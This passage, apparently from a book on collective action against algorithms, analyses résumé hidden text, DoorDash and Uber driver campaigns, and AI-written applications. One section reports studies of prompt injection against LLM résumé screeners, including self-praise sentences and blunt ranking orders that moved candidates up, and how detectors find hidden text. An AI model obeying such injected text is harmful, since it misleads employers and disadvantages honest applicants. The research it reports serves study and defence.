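The model assumes that training is equally difficult for both groups. If one group has worse schools or less money, its members may not be able to get the training however well they coordinate. The strategy also leaves the people whom employers underestimate to change the employers' minds, and training is a far greater burden on each of them than adding a dash to a résumé.

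## Hidden text and AI-written applications: many applicants acting alike without agreement

Planting a mark requires people to agree on a plan and carry it out together. Applicants can also act alike because each separately had the same idea. Some hide text in their résumés for software to read, and many more have a language model write their applications. Nobody has to recruit them, but each person's gain tends to shrink as others do the same.

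### How common hidden text is

Hidden text is text that software reads but a person looking at the page would not notice. Security researchers treat it as a form of prompt injection, which means inserting text into a language model's input to steer its answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for it in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

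In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 95.7% in the other, the hidden text contained only keywords or credentials, such as lists of skills, certificates, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and no instructions to the software. Hiding keywords makes sense if the system matches résumés against the advertisement before a language model judges them. The practice is also older than screening by language models. In the longer-running dataset, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés between 2019 and 2023, about 1.2% in 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants first learned the trick through publicity, which later made them afraid of getting caught.

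The detector works in two stages. Fixed rules pick out passages that a person would have trouble seeing, and a language model then classifies each one as a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting, such as a leftover watermark. Checking a résumé takes about 1.4 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent. A second detector uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with the text that software extracts from them and identify what is missing from the pictures. It wrongly flags fewer résumés but costs over a hundred times as much. Two general-purpose detectors, which examine only the wording, found 7% or less of the résumés with hidden text, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one. A third found 87%, but it flagged nearly every résumé, including those without hidden text.

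Manual checks suggest that about 86% of the cheaper detector's flags were correct. Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a lower bound, partly because they found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged. But even if 2% of such résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in eight. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or a few times higher.

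These applicants had no common mark that a system retrained on their résumés could have learned, although one percent would have been more than enough to plant a signal in the freelancer résumé experiment. Each hid keywords that suited her own application, and none of them controlled the label. It is also unclear whether the hidden text helped anyone, since the researchers had no record of who got an interview.

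### Self-praise in a pool of ten

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether added text can move an applicant up a ranking. The researchers asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job, all with five years of experience. They then gave one résumé an extra sentence that called the candidate exceptionally well qualified but added no new facts. Both models received the résumés as plain text, so the test did not involve hiding the sentence.

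With DeepSeek-V3.2, the praised candidate rose by 4.158 places on average and improved her position in 86% of rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, she rose by only 0.638 places and improved in 7% of rounds. GPT-4o-mini responded more to a blunt order to rank the candidate above everyone else, which raised her by 2.4 places. An applicant rarely knows which model an employer uses, so she can't tell whether her sentence will move her up several places or hardly at all.

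The researchers then added the sentence of praise to more of the ten résumés. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain per candidate fell steadily and was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés included the sentence. Baxi and colleagues explain that the candidates were competing for a fixed number of top places, so the sentence stopped setting anyone apart.

Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a model always ranks candidates with the sentence above those without it, and otherwise ranks at random. If k of N candidates use the sentence, their average place improves from (N + 1)/2 to (k + 1)/2. Each of them gains (N − k)/2 places, and everybody else loses k/2. In a pool of ten, that gives:

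| Candidates using the sentence | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 3 | 3.5 places | 1.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 10 | 0 | no one left |

DeepSeek-V3.2's average of 4.158 places for a single user is therefore close to the most that any sentence could achieve.

Each candidate still has a reason to add the sentence even as the gain from using it shrinks. In a pool of N candidates where k others use the sentence, a candidate who adds it can expect to finish in place (k + 2)/2, and one who doesn't can expect place (N + k + 1)/2. The difference is (N − 1)/2, or 4.5 places in a pool of ten, however many others already use it. The tenth candidate therefore has as much reason to add the sentence as the first, even though once all ten use it, their expected places are the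 same as if none had.

Applicants can free ride on a planted dash, but an applicant who leaves out the self-praise falls behind everyone who included it. This helps to explain how such habits can spread without an organiser to persuade people to join.

Real applicants vary in quality, so Baxi and colleagues also tested a pool of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. When one of the less experienced candidates added the praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved her up about three places on average, although she rose in only 41% of rounds. The blunt order moved her up 6.5 places. If the model otherwise ranked people by experience, she would have risen from about eighth place to near the top, ahead of candidates with ordinary résumés and twice her experience. The praise had no effect with GPT-4o-mini, but the order moved her up 2.6 places.

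The experiment tested two short passages for one job and measured only the ranking. Real applicant pools can also be much larger. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications. If 1% of those applicants used text that worked perfectly, 24 people would compete for perhaps ten interviews, so the gains would start to shrink while few applicants were using it.

### When every qualified applicant uses the same mark

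A planted signal changes what a model learns, whereas self-praise only affects the output of a model that has already been trained. If all the candidates in the experiment had dropped the self-praising sentence, the next ranking would have been the same as if nobody had ever used it. A planted signal keeps working until the firm retrains the model or removes the signal. Both tactics are limited by the same shortage of places.

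Suppose 150 people apply for ten jobs. One hundred of them are qualified, but the model can't tell which, so everyone has a 6.7% chance. If ten of the qualified applicants put a mark in their applications and the model learns to rank marked applications first, all ten get jobs. If all 100 qualified applicants use the mark, each has a 10% chance. If the other 50 use it too, everyone's chance returns to 6.7%.

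The success measure S from the original theory would be 100% in all three cases, because it measures how often the model responds to the mark, not who gets hired. When all the qualified applicants and nobody else use the mark, they gain only at the expense of the 50 unqualified people, since the mark gives no qualified applicant an advantage over another. The employer would also benefit, because it would no longer hire unqualified people by mistake. However, nothing prevents unqualified applicants from using a dash too.

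A fixed pass mark only moves the competition to a later stage. Pymetrics recommended anyone who scored at least 0.5, so in principle every applicant could have learned to play well enough to pass. The employer would still have had the same number of jobs and would have had to choose among the applicants in some other way.

### Why a tailored letter was worth reading

A mark keeps separating qualified people from others only if the others find it harder to produce. Economists call such a mark a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's work in 1973. Suppose that sending a letter tailored to the job raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $2. A capable programmer can write one in a minute, which costs her $1 of her time. A weaker one has to puzzle out what the job involves, which costs him $4. Only the capable programmer will write the letter, so even a client who doesn't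 care about letters can treat a tailored one as a sign of ability.

The client can use the letter to tell the two workers apart as long as writing it is worth the effort for the abler worker but not for the weaker one. With a language model, writing it takes almost no effort, so it becomes worthwhile for both. Everyone then sends a tailored letter, and the client learns nothing from it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether this happened on Freelancer.com, where clients post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a button that writes a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Clients can't see who used it. They had good reason to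 value any information beyond the price, because they were receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each letter, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about the particular job, such as whether the writer has read the details and understands the goal. The other four are about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The score is

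s = (18/28) · (2 × job-specific points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. A letter gets no job-specific points if less than 4% of it differs from another letter by the same person. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand and found that the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

### What changed on the platform

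The table compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. The "after" figures for letters cover applications sent from late March 2024 onwards, when freelancers and clients had had time to adjust.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| What a typical step up in tailoring was worth | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

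A "typical step" is one standard deviation, and the dollar figures measure clients' willingness to pay. Before ChatGPT, a freelancer whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored was as likely to get the job as one who asked for $25.67 less. Afterwards, the same advantage was worth $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value per point fell more steeply, from roughly $9 to $3.

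Clients had reason to lose interest. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of this was because freelancers who spent more time on an application tended both to tailor the letter more and to do the job well. Time spent still predicted good work afterwards, but clients could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the platform's button, those that had taken longer were less tailored. The letters' scores varied even more than before, but clients could no longer use the differences to tell who would do good work.

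The same records show the shortage of places. Applications per job more than doubled, while the share of jobs filled hardly changed, so each application's chance of leading to a hire fell by more than half.

The link between tailoring and hiring began to weaken after ChatGPT's release and weakened further after the platform introduced its button. This timing is consistent with language models being the cause, but a comparison of two periods can't prove it, because clients may also have started posting different kinds of jobs. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million applications from 2023 and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the client) fell by 52% after the button's launch. The drop came within a month and was larger among experienced clients.

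Freelancers had used the button for only 16.8% of the letters, although some were surely using ChatGPT as well. The correlation also fell for letters written without the button, since clients couldn't tell the two kinds apart. A freelancer who wrote her own letter carefully lost much of the credit for it because others were using AI. The button improved tailoring most for people whose earlier letters were the least tailored. Members who could use it were about 5% more likely to get a callback, but Cui and colleagues warn that this estimate is not robust.

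Mass behaviour changed what employers infer from an application, though nobody planned it. The change was in employers' own judgement, since Freelancer.com's ranking relies mostly on reputation and ignores the letters. But a hiring model trained on the platform's records would probably have changed in the same way. It could have learned to favour tailored letters from the 2021 records. By 2024, letters with high and low scores won jobs about equally often, so a model would have learned little from them.

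### What the simulation adds

The platform doesn't record ability, so its data can't show whether clients ended up hiring less able people. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In the model, each freelancer has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into her letter, and abler people find that effort easier. The client sees the price, the letter and facts such as reputation and country, then picks the applicant who seems the best value, or nobody. Galdin and Silbert inferred abilities and costs from the prices and effort that freelancers had actually chosen, assuming those choices were sensible.

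According to these estimates, clients would have paid about $52 more for an applicant whose ability was one standard deviation higher, and the letter was their best indicator of ability. A letter's score had a correlation of 0.55 with its writer's ability. Reputation, country and time of application together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

The researchers then simulated the same market without letters. Clients hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers with high costs were the worst affected. Clients hired them 24% less often because they could no longer use a good letter to justify a high price. Abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so clients who chose mainly by price tended to choose weaker workers. Average pay fell by 5%, and freelancers as a group were 4% worse off, even after counting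 the time they saved on writing. Clients were better off by less than 1%, because lower prices more than made up for weaker workers.

These figures come from a simulation of an extreme case in which letters carry no information. The actual shift was probably smaller, because in 2024 clients were still willing to pay more than half of what they would have paid before for a typical improvement in tailoring. Later papers sometimes treat the simulated effect as an observed one. For example, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites the 19% as direct evidence of what AI did to able workers.

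Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Cui and colleagues found no sign that the total number of hires or average pay changed after the button launched, but their data end five months later. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, about as much as in the simulation, though much else in the market had changed by then.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in theory that giving applicants AI can either reduce or increase an employer's hiring mistakes. It might reduce them if, for example, employers had used cover letters mainly to reward fluent English in jobs that don't need it. AI may also make little difference to who gets an interview. In two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring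 them more invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

### Models that prefer their own writing

When the employer uses a language model too, an applicant's choice of model can matter. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without being told which was which.

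After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in quality, the larger models chose their own summaries more often than the person's by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picked its own summary 91% of the time. The gap was much narrower for small models, and the smallest showed no such preference. Because quality is hard to measure, the researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this test tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the other one.

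Xu and colleagues then simulated a shortlist. In each pool, ten résumés competed for four interviews, five written by people and five rewritten by the screening model. Depending on the occupation, the rewritten versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If the model had rewritten all ten résumés, none would have had this advantage, and four would still have got interviews.

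The bias can be reduced. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a summary cut the gap from 79 points to 30 in one case, but only from 72 to 60 in another. Having the model vote alongside two small models reduced the gap to 23–30 points for all three models tested.

Preferences between one model's writing and another's were weaker and less consistent. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 to 16 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

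Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the same models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators had only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points over the average. When they also had the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, and the strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points. One evaluator, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost no preference for its own letters. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones on their CVs alone.

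Small differences still matter to people near the cut-off. In the worst pairing of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one only because of which model had written the letters. The letters that did worst came from two small models that run free on a laptop, so applicants who can't pay for a subscription may be at a slight disadvantage.

### How imitation differs from a campaign

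Applicants who hide keywords or send AI-written letters want a job, unlike people who plant a mark to change the model. They would rather the system stayed as it was, because their method works only while employers still reward what they are imitating. Clients learned to ignore letters although no freelancer intended this, and the freelancers who wrote good letters were worse off.

Imitators also have no shared rule about honesty. A group can decide to mark only accurate résumés and expel members who invent skills, but an applicant acting alone sets her own rules, knowing that others may be less scrupulous. Even if every skill listed in hidden text is real, the text deceives the human reader about what the software is reading. The detectors can identify hidden text but not whether it is false. An AI-written letter can be accurate and still mislead, because it suggests that the sender has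 thought about the job. On Freelancer.com, most people who used the AI writing button sent the result with little or no editing.

Planted marks and imitation also benefit different people. A planted mark that works can help anyone who uses it, including people who did nothing to plant it. With imitation, the first few to try something gain the most, and those who join later mainly avoid falling behind. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the least able freelancers gained, the most able lost, and freelancers as a whole were worse off, a result a union would be unlikely to choose for its members.

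If applicants did coordinate, their best plan might be to agree not to use the trick. Ten candidates would have the same average rank whether they all included the self-praise or all left it out, but leaving it out would give the employer more honest résumés. Any one of them could still gain up to 4.5 places by breaking the agreement, and the others would probably never find out, because people applying for the same job seldom know each other or see each other's applications.

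## DoorDash drivers who declined low-paying orders together

People applying for the same job can rarely hold each other to an agreement. In 2019, some drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, tried to do so through a Facebook group, although they also competed with one another. They agreed to decline any order that paid less than $7, believing that DoorDash followed a fixed rule of offering each declined order to another driver for slightly more money. Because such a rule doesn't learn, any success had to come from many drivers refusing the same orders.

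### The $7 rule

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos launched the #DeclineNow group in October 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). They had met while waiting for Uber passengers at an airport in Pennsylvania. Their threshold for accepting an order was more than double DoorDash's $3 minimum. Drivers could refuse any order because they were independent contractors, and their market was small enough that a few refusals made a difference. Levy declined about 99% of the orders he was offered and kept busy with the rest.

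*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) puts the raise in an order's pay at $0.25 per refusal, an estimate that drivers often gave in online forums. The raise applies only to the refused order and goes to whoever accepts it. A driver who refuses a $3 order therefore gains nothing from her own refusal unless the order comes back to her, but she does gain when other drivers have already refused an order that reaches her.

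Many low-paying orders were hardly worth taking anyway. Sigg and colleagues cite a report by the campaign group Working Washington in which drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses. The report was based on just over 200 data points from drivers.

The Facebook group had more than 26,000 members when Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* appeared, and Bloomberg News put the number at 40,000 in April 2021. DoorDash reported over 6 million drivers in 2022, so even if every member followed the rule, they would have been under 1% of the workforce. That share matters less than it would for a mark planted in training data, because DoorDash offers each order only to nearby drivers, so a few dozen members in one town could matter more than thousands spread across the country.

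Moderators enforced the agreement by suspending people who questioned the $7 minimum. One former moderator told Bloomberg News that she had suspended hundreds before leaving because of what she called a toxic atmosphere. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might have contributed to any success the group had, since people seldom stick to such agreements without some consequence for breaking them. But moderators could punish members only for what they wrote about the minimum, since they presumably couldn't see who accepted orders below it.

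Some drivers also objected to the rule itself. Amy Lee, a driver who runs a website about gig work, argued that a single national minimum made little sense when fuel costs and the supply of orders vary by place. One member told Vice that $7 was only a floor, and that a driver might accept it for a two-mile trip but refuse it for a ten-mile one.

### Sixteen refusals in a row

Sigg and colleagues built a model of the campaign to work out who gains from it. Each order starts at a base pay r, and the platform offers it to an idle driver picked at random. Members of the collective decline anything below a threshold τ, while non-members accept any pay. After each refusal, the platform adds an increment δ and picks again from all the idle drivers, including the one who has just refused. The order therefore reaches the threshold after

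Z = (τ − r)/δ

refusals. If r is $3, τ is $7 and δ is $0.25, Z is 16.

Let q be the share of idle drivers who are members. The platform picks k members in a row with probability q^k, so the average raise across all orders is

δ · (q + q² + … + q^Z).

A member gets the order only if the platform offers it to members Z + 1 times in a row. Here Z = 16, so members decline 16 times to raise the pay and then one accepts. The probability of this is q^(Z+1). The table shows the results for r = $3, assuming q stays constant.

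| Share of idle drivers who are members (q) | Average pay per order | Share of orders that non-members take |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.25 | over 99.9% |
| 75% | $3.74 | 99% |
| 90% | $4.83 | 83% |
| 99% | $6.68 | 16% |
| 100% | $7.00 | none |

When half the idle drivers decline low-paying orders together, average pay rises by only about $0.25, and the participating drivers get about one in every 131,000 orders. When 90% take part, average pay rises by about $1.83, but the 10% who don't still get 83% of the orders.

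If ten drivers are idle and nine are members, the tenth gets 83% of the orders, at an average of $4.40. Each member gets just under 2% of the orders at $7, or about 13 cents per incoming order. If all ten had accepted everything, each would have averaged 30 cents per incoming order. The members have therefore cut their own earnings by more than half and raised the outsider's from 30 cents to $3.67. This free riding is harsher than with a planted mark, because the outsider also takes work away from the people who raised the pay.

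Sigg and colleagues assume that a driver travels six miles per order at $0.60 a mile, so a $3 order costs $3.60 to deliver. Counting that cost, each member in the example goes from losing about 6 cents per incoming order to making about 6 cents. But refusing an order that loses money makes sense for any driver, even without a campaign. In their own simulations, they set base pay at $4, so every order covers its costs and a member who refuses one gives up some profit.

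### Why spare drivers decide the result

In reality q varies. While a non-member is delivering an order, members make up a larger share of the idle drivers. If all the non-members are out on deliveries, q is 1 and the pay for the next order rises to $7. How often this happens depends on how many drivers there are relative to orders.

Sigg and colleagues assume that one order arrives every minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers are enough to serve all customers. They measure labour oversupply by dividing the total number of drivers, N, by the number needed, b. A ratio above 1 means some drivers are waiting.

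If half of 40 drivers are members, the 20 non-members can deliver at most 20 of every 30 orders. The other ten have to go to members, at $7 each. Nearly all the non-members are busy at any moment, so members make up around 90% of the idle drivers but only half the workforce.

If 50 of 100 drivers are members, the other 50 can handle every order. About 20 non-members are idle at any time, along with the 50 members, so q is about 71%. Members get roughly one order in 300, and average pay is about $3.62. Half the drivers are members in both cases, but adding 60 drivers makes membership almost worthless. To be sure of any orders in this larger market, the collective would have to recruit more than 70 of the 100 drivers.

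When there are fewer drivers than the work requires, at most one is idle at a time. If she is a member, the platform keeps offering her the same order until it reaches $7. Sigg and colleagues prove that members then earn more than non-members by

(n/b)(τ − r)

an hour, where n is the number of orders per hour. With 60 orders an hour and base pay of $4, that is $6. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign, because no one else's refusals reach them. The formula doesn't contain the size of the collective, so a single stubborn driver would gain as much as a thousand. Coordination becomes necessary only when there are spare drivers, which is also when it starts to fail.

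### Average gains and individual gains

Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver's income rises whatever the size of the collective and however many drivers are waiting. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that the number of customers is fixed, that refusals never leave an order undelivered while a driver is idle, and that pay can only go up. Some drivers must therefore earn more, though they may be mostly non-members.

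Whether a driver does better by joining than by staying out is a harder question. With oversupply, joining is sure to pay if

N/b < [w − αR/(1 − α)] / [(1 − α)w + αv].

Here α is the share of drivers who are members, v is what a driver keeps from an order at base pay after driving costs, w is what she keeps from an order at the threshold, and R is the average raise per order that goes to non-members. A larger R makes free riding more profitable and the condition harder to meet. With $4 base pay and R set to zero, the most favourable case, the limit on oversupply is about 1.1 if a tenth of drivers join, 1.8 if half join and 4.9 if nine in ten join. R is always above zero when drivers are waiting, so the theorem's actual limits are lower. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so joining can still pay when oversupply is somewhat above those limits.

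Each simulation covered 30 to 150 drivers over 10,000 minutes, and joining stopped being profitable close to the point given by the theorem. Free riders did best when the collective was large and oversupply was slight. A small collective sometimes raised average income more with a few spare drivers than with none, because some of its refusals then raised pay for other drivers. In another version, the platform considered only ten randomly chosen idle drivers for each order, to imitate its search for someone nearby. Members did slightly better, and joining was profitable in smaller collectives.

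Real markets may be much more crowded than these limits allow. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city where 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers were available for fewer than 75 jobs. The delivery market in the Lehigh Valley may have been less crowded, which would help explain why the founders thought a small group could succeed there, but no one has published the figures.

### Working in shifts

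If the problem is too many drivers at once, members can reduce it by not all working at once. Sigg and colleagues propose that the collective divide itself into up to four shifts of six hours. Splitting a collective of αN drivers into s shifts leaves

N − (α − α/s)N

drivers at work at any time.

Suppose 80 out of 100 drivers are members. If they all work the same six hours, they get roughly 26 orders an hour between them, or about one each every three hours. If they split into four six-hour shifts instead, 20 members work alongside the 20 non-members at any time, which is the 40-driver market described above. Those 20 members get at least 20 orders an hour between them, or one each per hour. Every member still works six hours but spends less of that time waiting.

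Shifts also leave fewer members on duty to refuse orders, so non-members take more of them while the pay offered is still rising. In the simulations, four shifts gave members the most income once the collective was large enough, and the required size rose with the number of drivers. The calculation treats every hour as equally busy, but demand is far higher at dinnertime than at four in the morning, and some members would have to work the night shift. Shifts also take more organisation than a price threshold, because members must work their agreed hours and stay away at other times, whereas a driver can decline an order without consulting anyone.

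### What happens outside the model

In the model, a refusal does no harm beyond the missed order. The platform doesn't penalise members, the food doesn't get cold and no customer cancels. DoorDash told Bloomberg News that drivers are always free to reject orders but that coordinated refusals slow down deliveries. As an example of the delay at another company, James Farrar, a campaigner for gig workers, reported that the offer for a Deliveroo job in Britain had risen by 52%, from £6.04 to £9.20, after drivers had refused it for 90 minutes. The increase supports the drivers' belief that refusals raise pay, but few customers would wait that long for a takeaway.

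The number of drivers is also fixed in the model. Higher pay would probably attract more of them, and DoorDash can recruit. Dubal told Bloomberg News that the company gives bonuses to new drivers, who don't know about the agreement and so act like strike-breakers. If 20 newcomers joined the market of 40 drivers, the non-members could deliver every order, and the members would no longer be guaranteed a third of them.

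The main evidence about DoorDash is a comparison that drivers ran themselves and Lee published. Drivers who accepted every order earned a gross $12.41 an hour over about nine hours of work, while drivers who declined low-paying ones earned $21.15. Nine hours is a short time, and the two groups may have worked in different places or at different times. Even if the gap is real, it shows that declining low-paying orders raised earnings, and a driver can do that alone by waiting for orders with better tips. Showing that the campaign raised pay would require comparing offers in towns with many members and towns with few. Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect.

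Sigg and colleagues also compiled an archive of 30 cases of collective action involving algorithms, drawn from forums, news reports and academic work. In eight cases people only shared information, and in most of the rest they coordinated their actions. Amazon delivery drivers hung phones in trees near pick-up points to get offers before their rivals. Drivers for Postmates, another delivery company, accepted only its higher-paying "Blitz" offers for a day. In a few cases people targeted training data. Fan-fiction writers, for example, published nonsense stories to spoil the data AI companies were collecting. None of the 30 cases involved job applicants changing the records on which an employer trains a screening model. The archive can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because it leaves out those that nobody reported.

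### Uber drivers who logged off together

The closest parallel in the archive comes from Uber, where drivers tried to raise the price of every ride in an area at once. Uber adds a surge fee when too few drivers are available to meet demand. If enough drivers switch off their apps, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. Drivers can then switch their apps back on and take passengers at the higher price. Like a refusal on DoorDash, this changes only the current price, so drivers have to repeat it each time.

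Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews and forum posts to describe how Uber drivers resisted and gamed the system that managed them. The University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* reports that the research covered drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts from one forum. In one post, a driver urged others to "stay logged off until surge", which shows that someone tried to organise a log-off but not that enough drivers joined in to change the fare.

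The best eyewitness account is from Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described how 120 to 150 drivers waiting in the airport's car park switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. In *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019), one driver said that they did it five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed. The airport drivers had an advantage over most gig workers because they were all in one place and could see who was taking part.

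Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, looked for signs of driver log-offs in Uber's prices. They collected about 28 million fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. At Reagan National, fares jumped repeatedly in the evening, although traffic was steady and the jumps did not follow the number of seats on arriving planes. The data begin about two weeks after the first news reports, so if log-offs caused the jumps, drivers kept logging off after the publicity. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had similar patterns. The researchers couldn't see how many drivers were online, so they considered log-offs a likely but unproven explanation for those cities.

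They also used a game with two drivers to explain when logging off makes sense. Suppose the ordinary fare is $10 and the surge fee would reach $5 if no drivers were available. With an average of 1.2 passengers for the two drivers, each earns an average of $6 if both stay online and $9 if both log off and then return. But if only one logs off, the other is certain to get a passenger at $10.83, while the one who logged off averages $2.17. Each driver therefore earns more by staying online, whatever the other does, so both end up with $6. With an average of 1.8 passengers, each earns more by logging off, averaging $9.78 instead of $9 if the other stays online and $13.50 instead of $12.22 if the other logs off too.

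As on DoorDash, acting together is easiest when there is plenty of work for each driver. The example assumes that passengers pay whatever fare the app sets. If higher fares put some passengers off, a driver who logs off is more likely to get no passenger, so logging off makes sense less often.

Nobody has measured whether log-offs raised drivers' total earnings. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, show in theory that log-offs might lower them. In their model, drivers log off when the fare falls below one level and return when it has risen above another, and it can be in each driver's interest to go along with this. But if the market is busy enough, drivers as a group earn less than they would at the steady fare that is best for passengers and drivers together. Some get the high fare, but many others get a lower one, and the total cost of drivers' waiting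 time rises. The drivers at Reagan National said that Uber's fares didn't cover their costs. If they were right, they may have had less to lose than the drivers in the model.

Tripathy's 2021 thesis, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, finds that the platform can also profit from the higher fares if passengers keep requesting rides. For cases where the platform loses, the thesis proposes a freeze period during which drivers who have switched off the app can't switch it back on. This would stop two-minute log-offs at no direct cost to the company, but it would also lock out drivers who had only stopped for coffee.

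### How the platforms changed their rules

In response to the airport reports, Lyft said in May 2019 that drivers who manipulated surge prices could lose their accounts. Uber told WJLA that it had "taken steps to address fraudulent behavior" and might remove drivers, according to Hypebeast's *Uber & Lyft Drivers Reportedly Rigging App to Create Surge Pricing*. Schröder and colleagues, citing an NPR broadcast from June 2019, add that a cap on the surge fee followed the reports. If the reports led to the cap, this is the clearest case of a campaign changing pay rules, and the change went against the drivers. Schröder and colleagues doubt that such a cap works, and think it might even encourage log-offs where passengers are very sensitive to price. Uber's penalties for declining trips predate the airport reports, since Yu and colleagues cite a 2017 Uber document about them.

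The link is weaker at DoorDash. In November 2019, a month after #DeclineNow began, the company emailed drivers about a new pay model. Before accepting an order, they would see a guaranteed minimum instead of the full amount including the tip. Vice quotes the email's stated aim, "to promote fairness across the platform". The change was part of a wider overhaul of how DoorDash handled tips, which a month-old Facebook group is unlikely to have caused, though the timing is suggestive. WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike* reports that the company later gave NPR a more direct reason for the change, which was that many drivers would repeatedly decline orders without high tips. This connects the change to refusals in general, not to the campaign.

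Hiding part of the tip makes a threshold harder to follow, because a driver can't tell exactly how much she is turning down. Vice describes one order that showed $13 and paid $20. Some members saw the full amount by running an old version of the app on a second phone.

DoorDash also appears to have lowered its minimum pay from $3 to $2, according to drivers in KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*. An order that starts at $2 needs 20 refusals instead of 16 to reach $7. If members make up 90% of idle drivers, the share of orders they get falls from 17% to 11%. There is no evidence that DoorDash made the cut to reduce that share.

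Rewards for accepting orders affect the campaign more directly. By 2021, drivers who accepted at least 70% of their offers and met some other conditions could become "Top Dashers". Vice reports that this gave them priority for new orders and let them work when the app limited the number of drivers. In 2024 DoorDash replaced this scheme with Silver, Gold and Platinum tiers, according to its *How We Made Dashing Even Better In 2024*. Drivers in higher tiers get higher priority for well-paid orders, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program*. The driver blog Ridesharing Driver reported that drivers in the pilot needed a 50% acceptance rate to get that priority. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes a test of a score out of 100 in which acceptance counts for 25 points. None of these pages mentions #DeclineNow, and a delivery company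 would ordinarily want its drivers to accept orders anyway.

Whatever the motive, giving priority to drivers with high acceptance rates undermines the strategy at its most important step. In the model, once an order's pay has risen to $7, any idle driver is equally likely to get it. If the platform offers it first to drivers with high acceptance rates, the members who refused it 16 times see it last.

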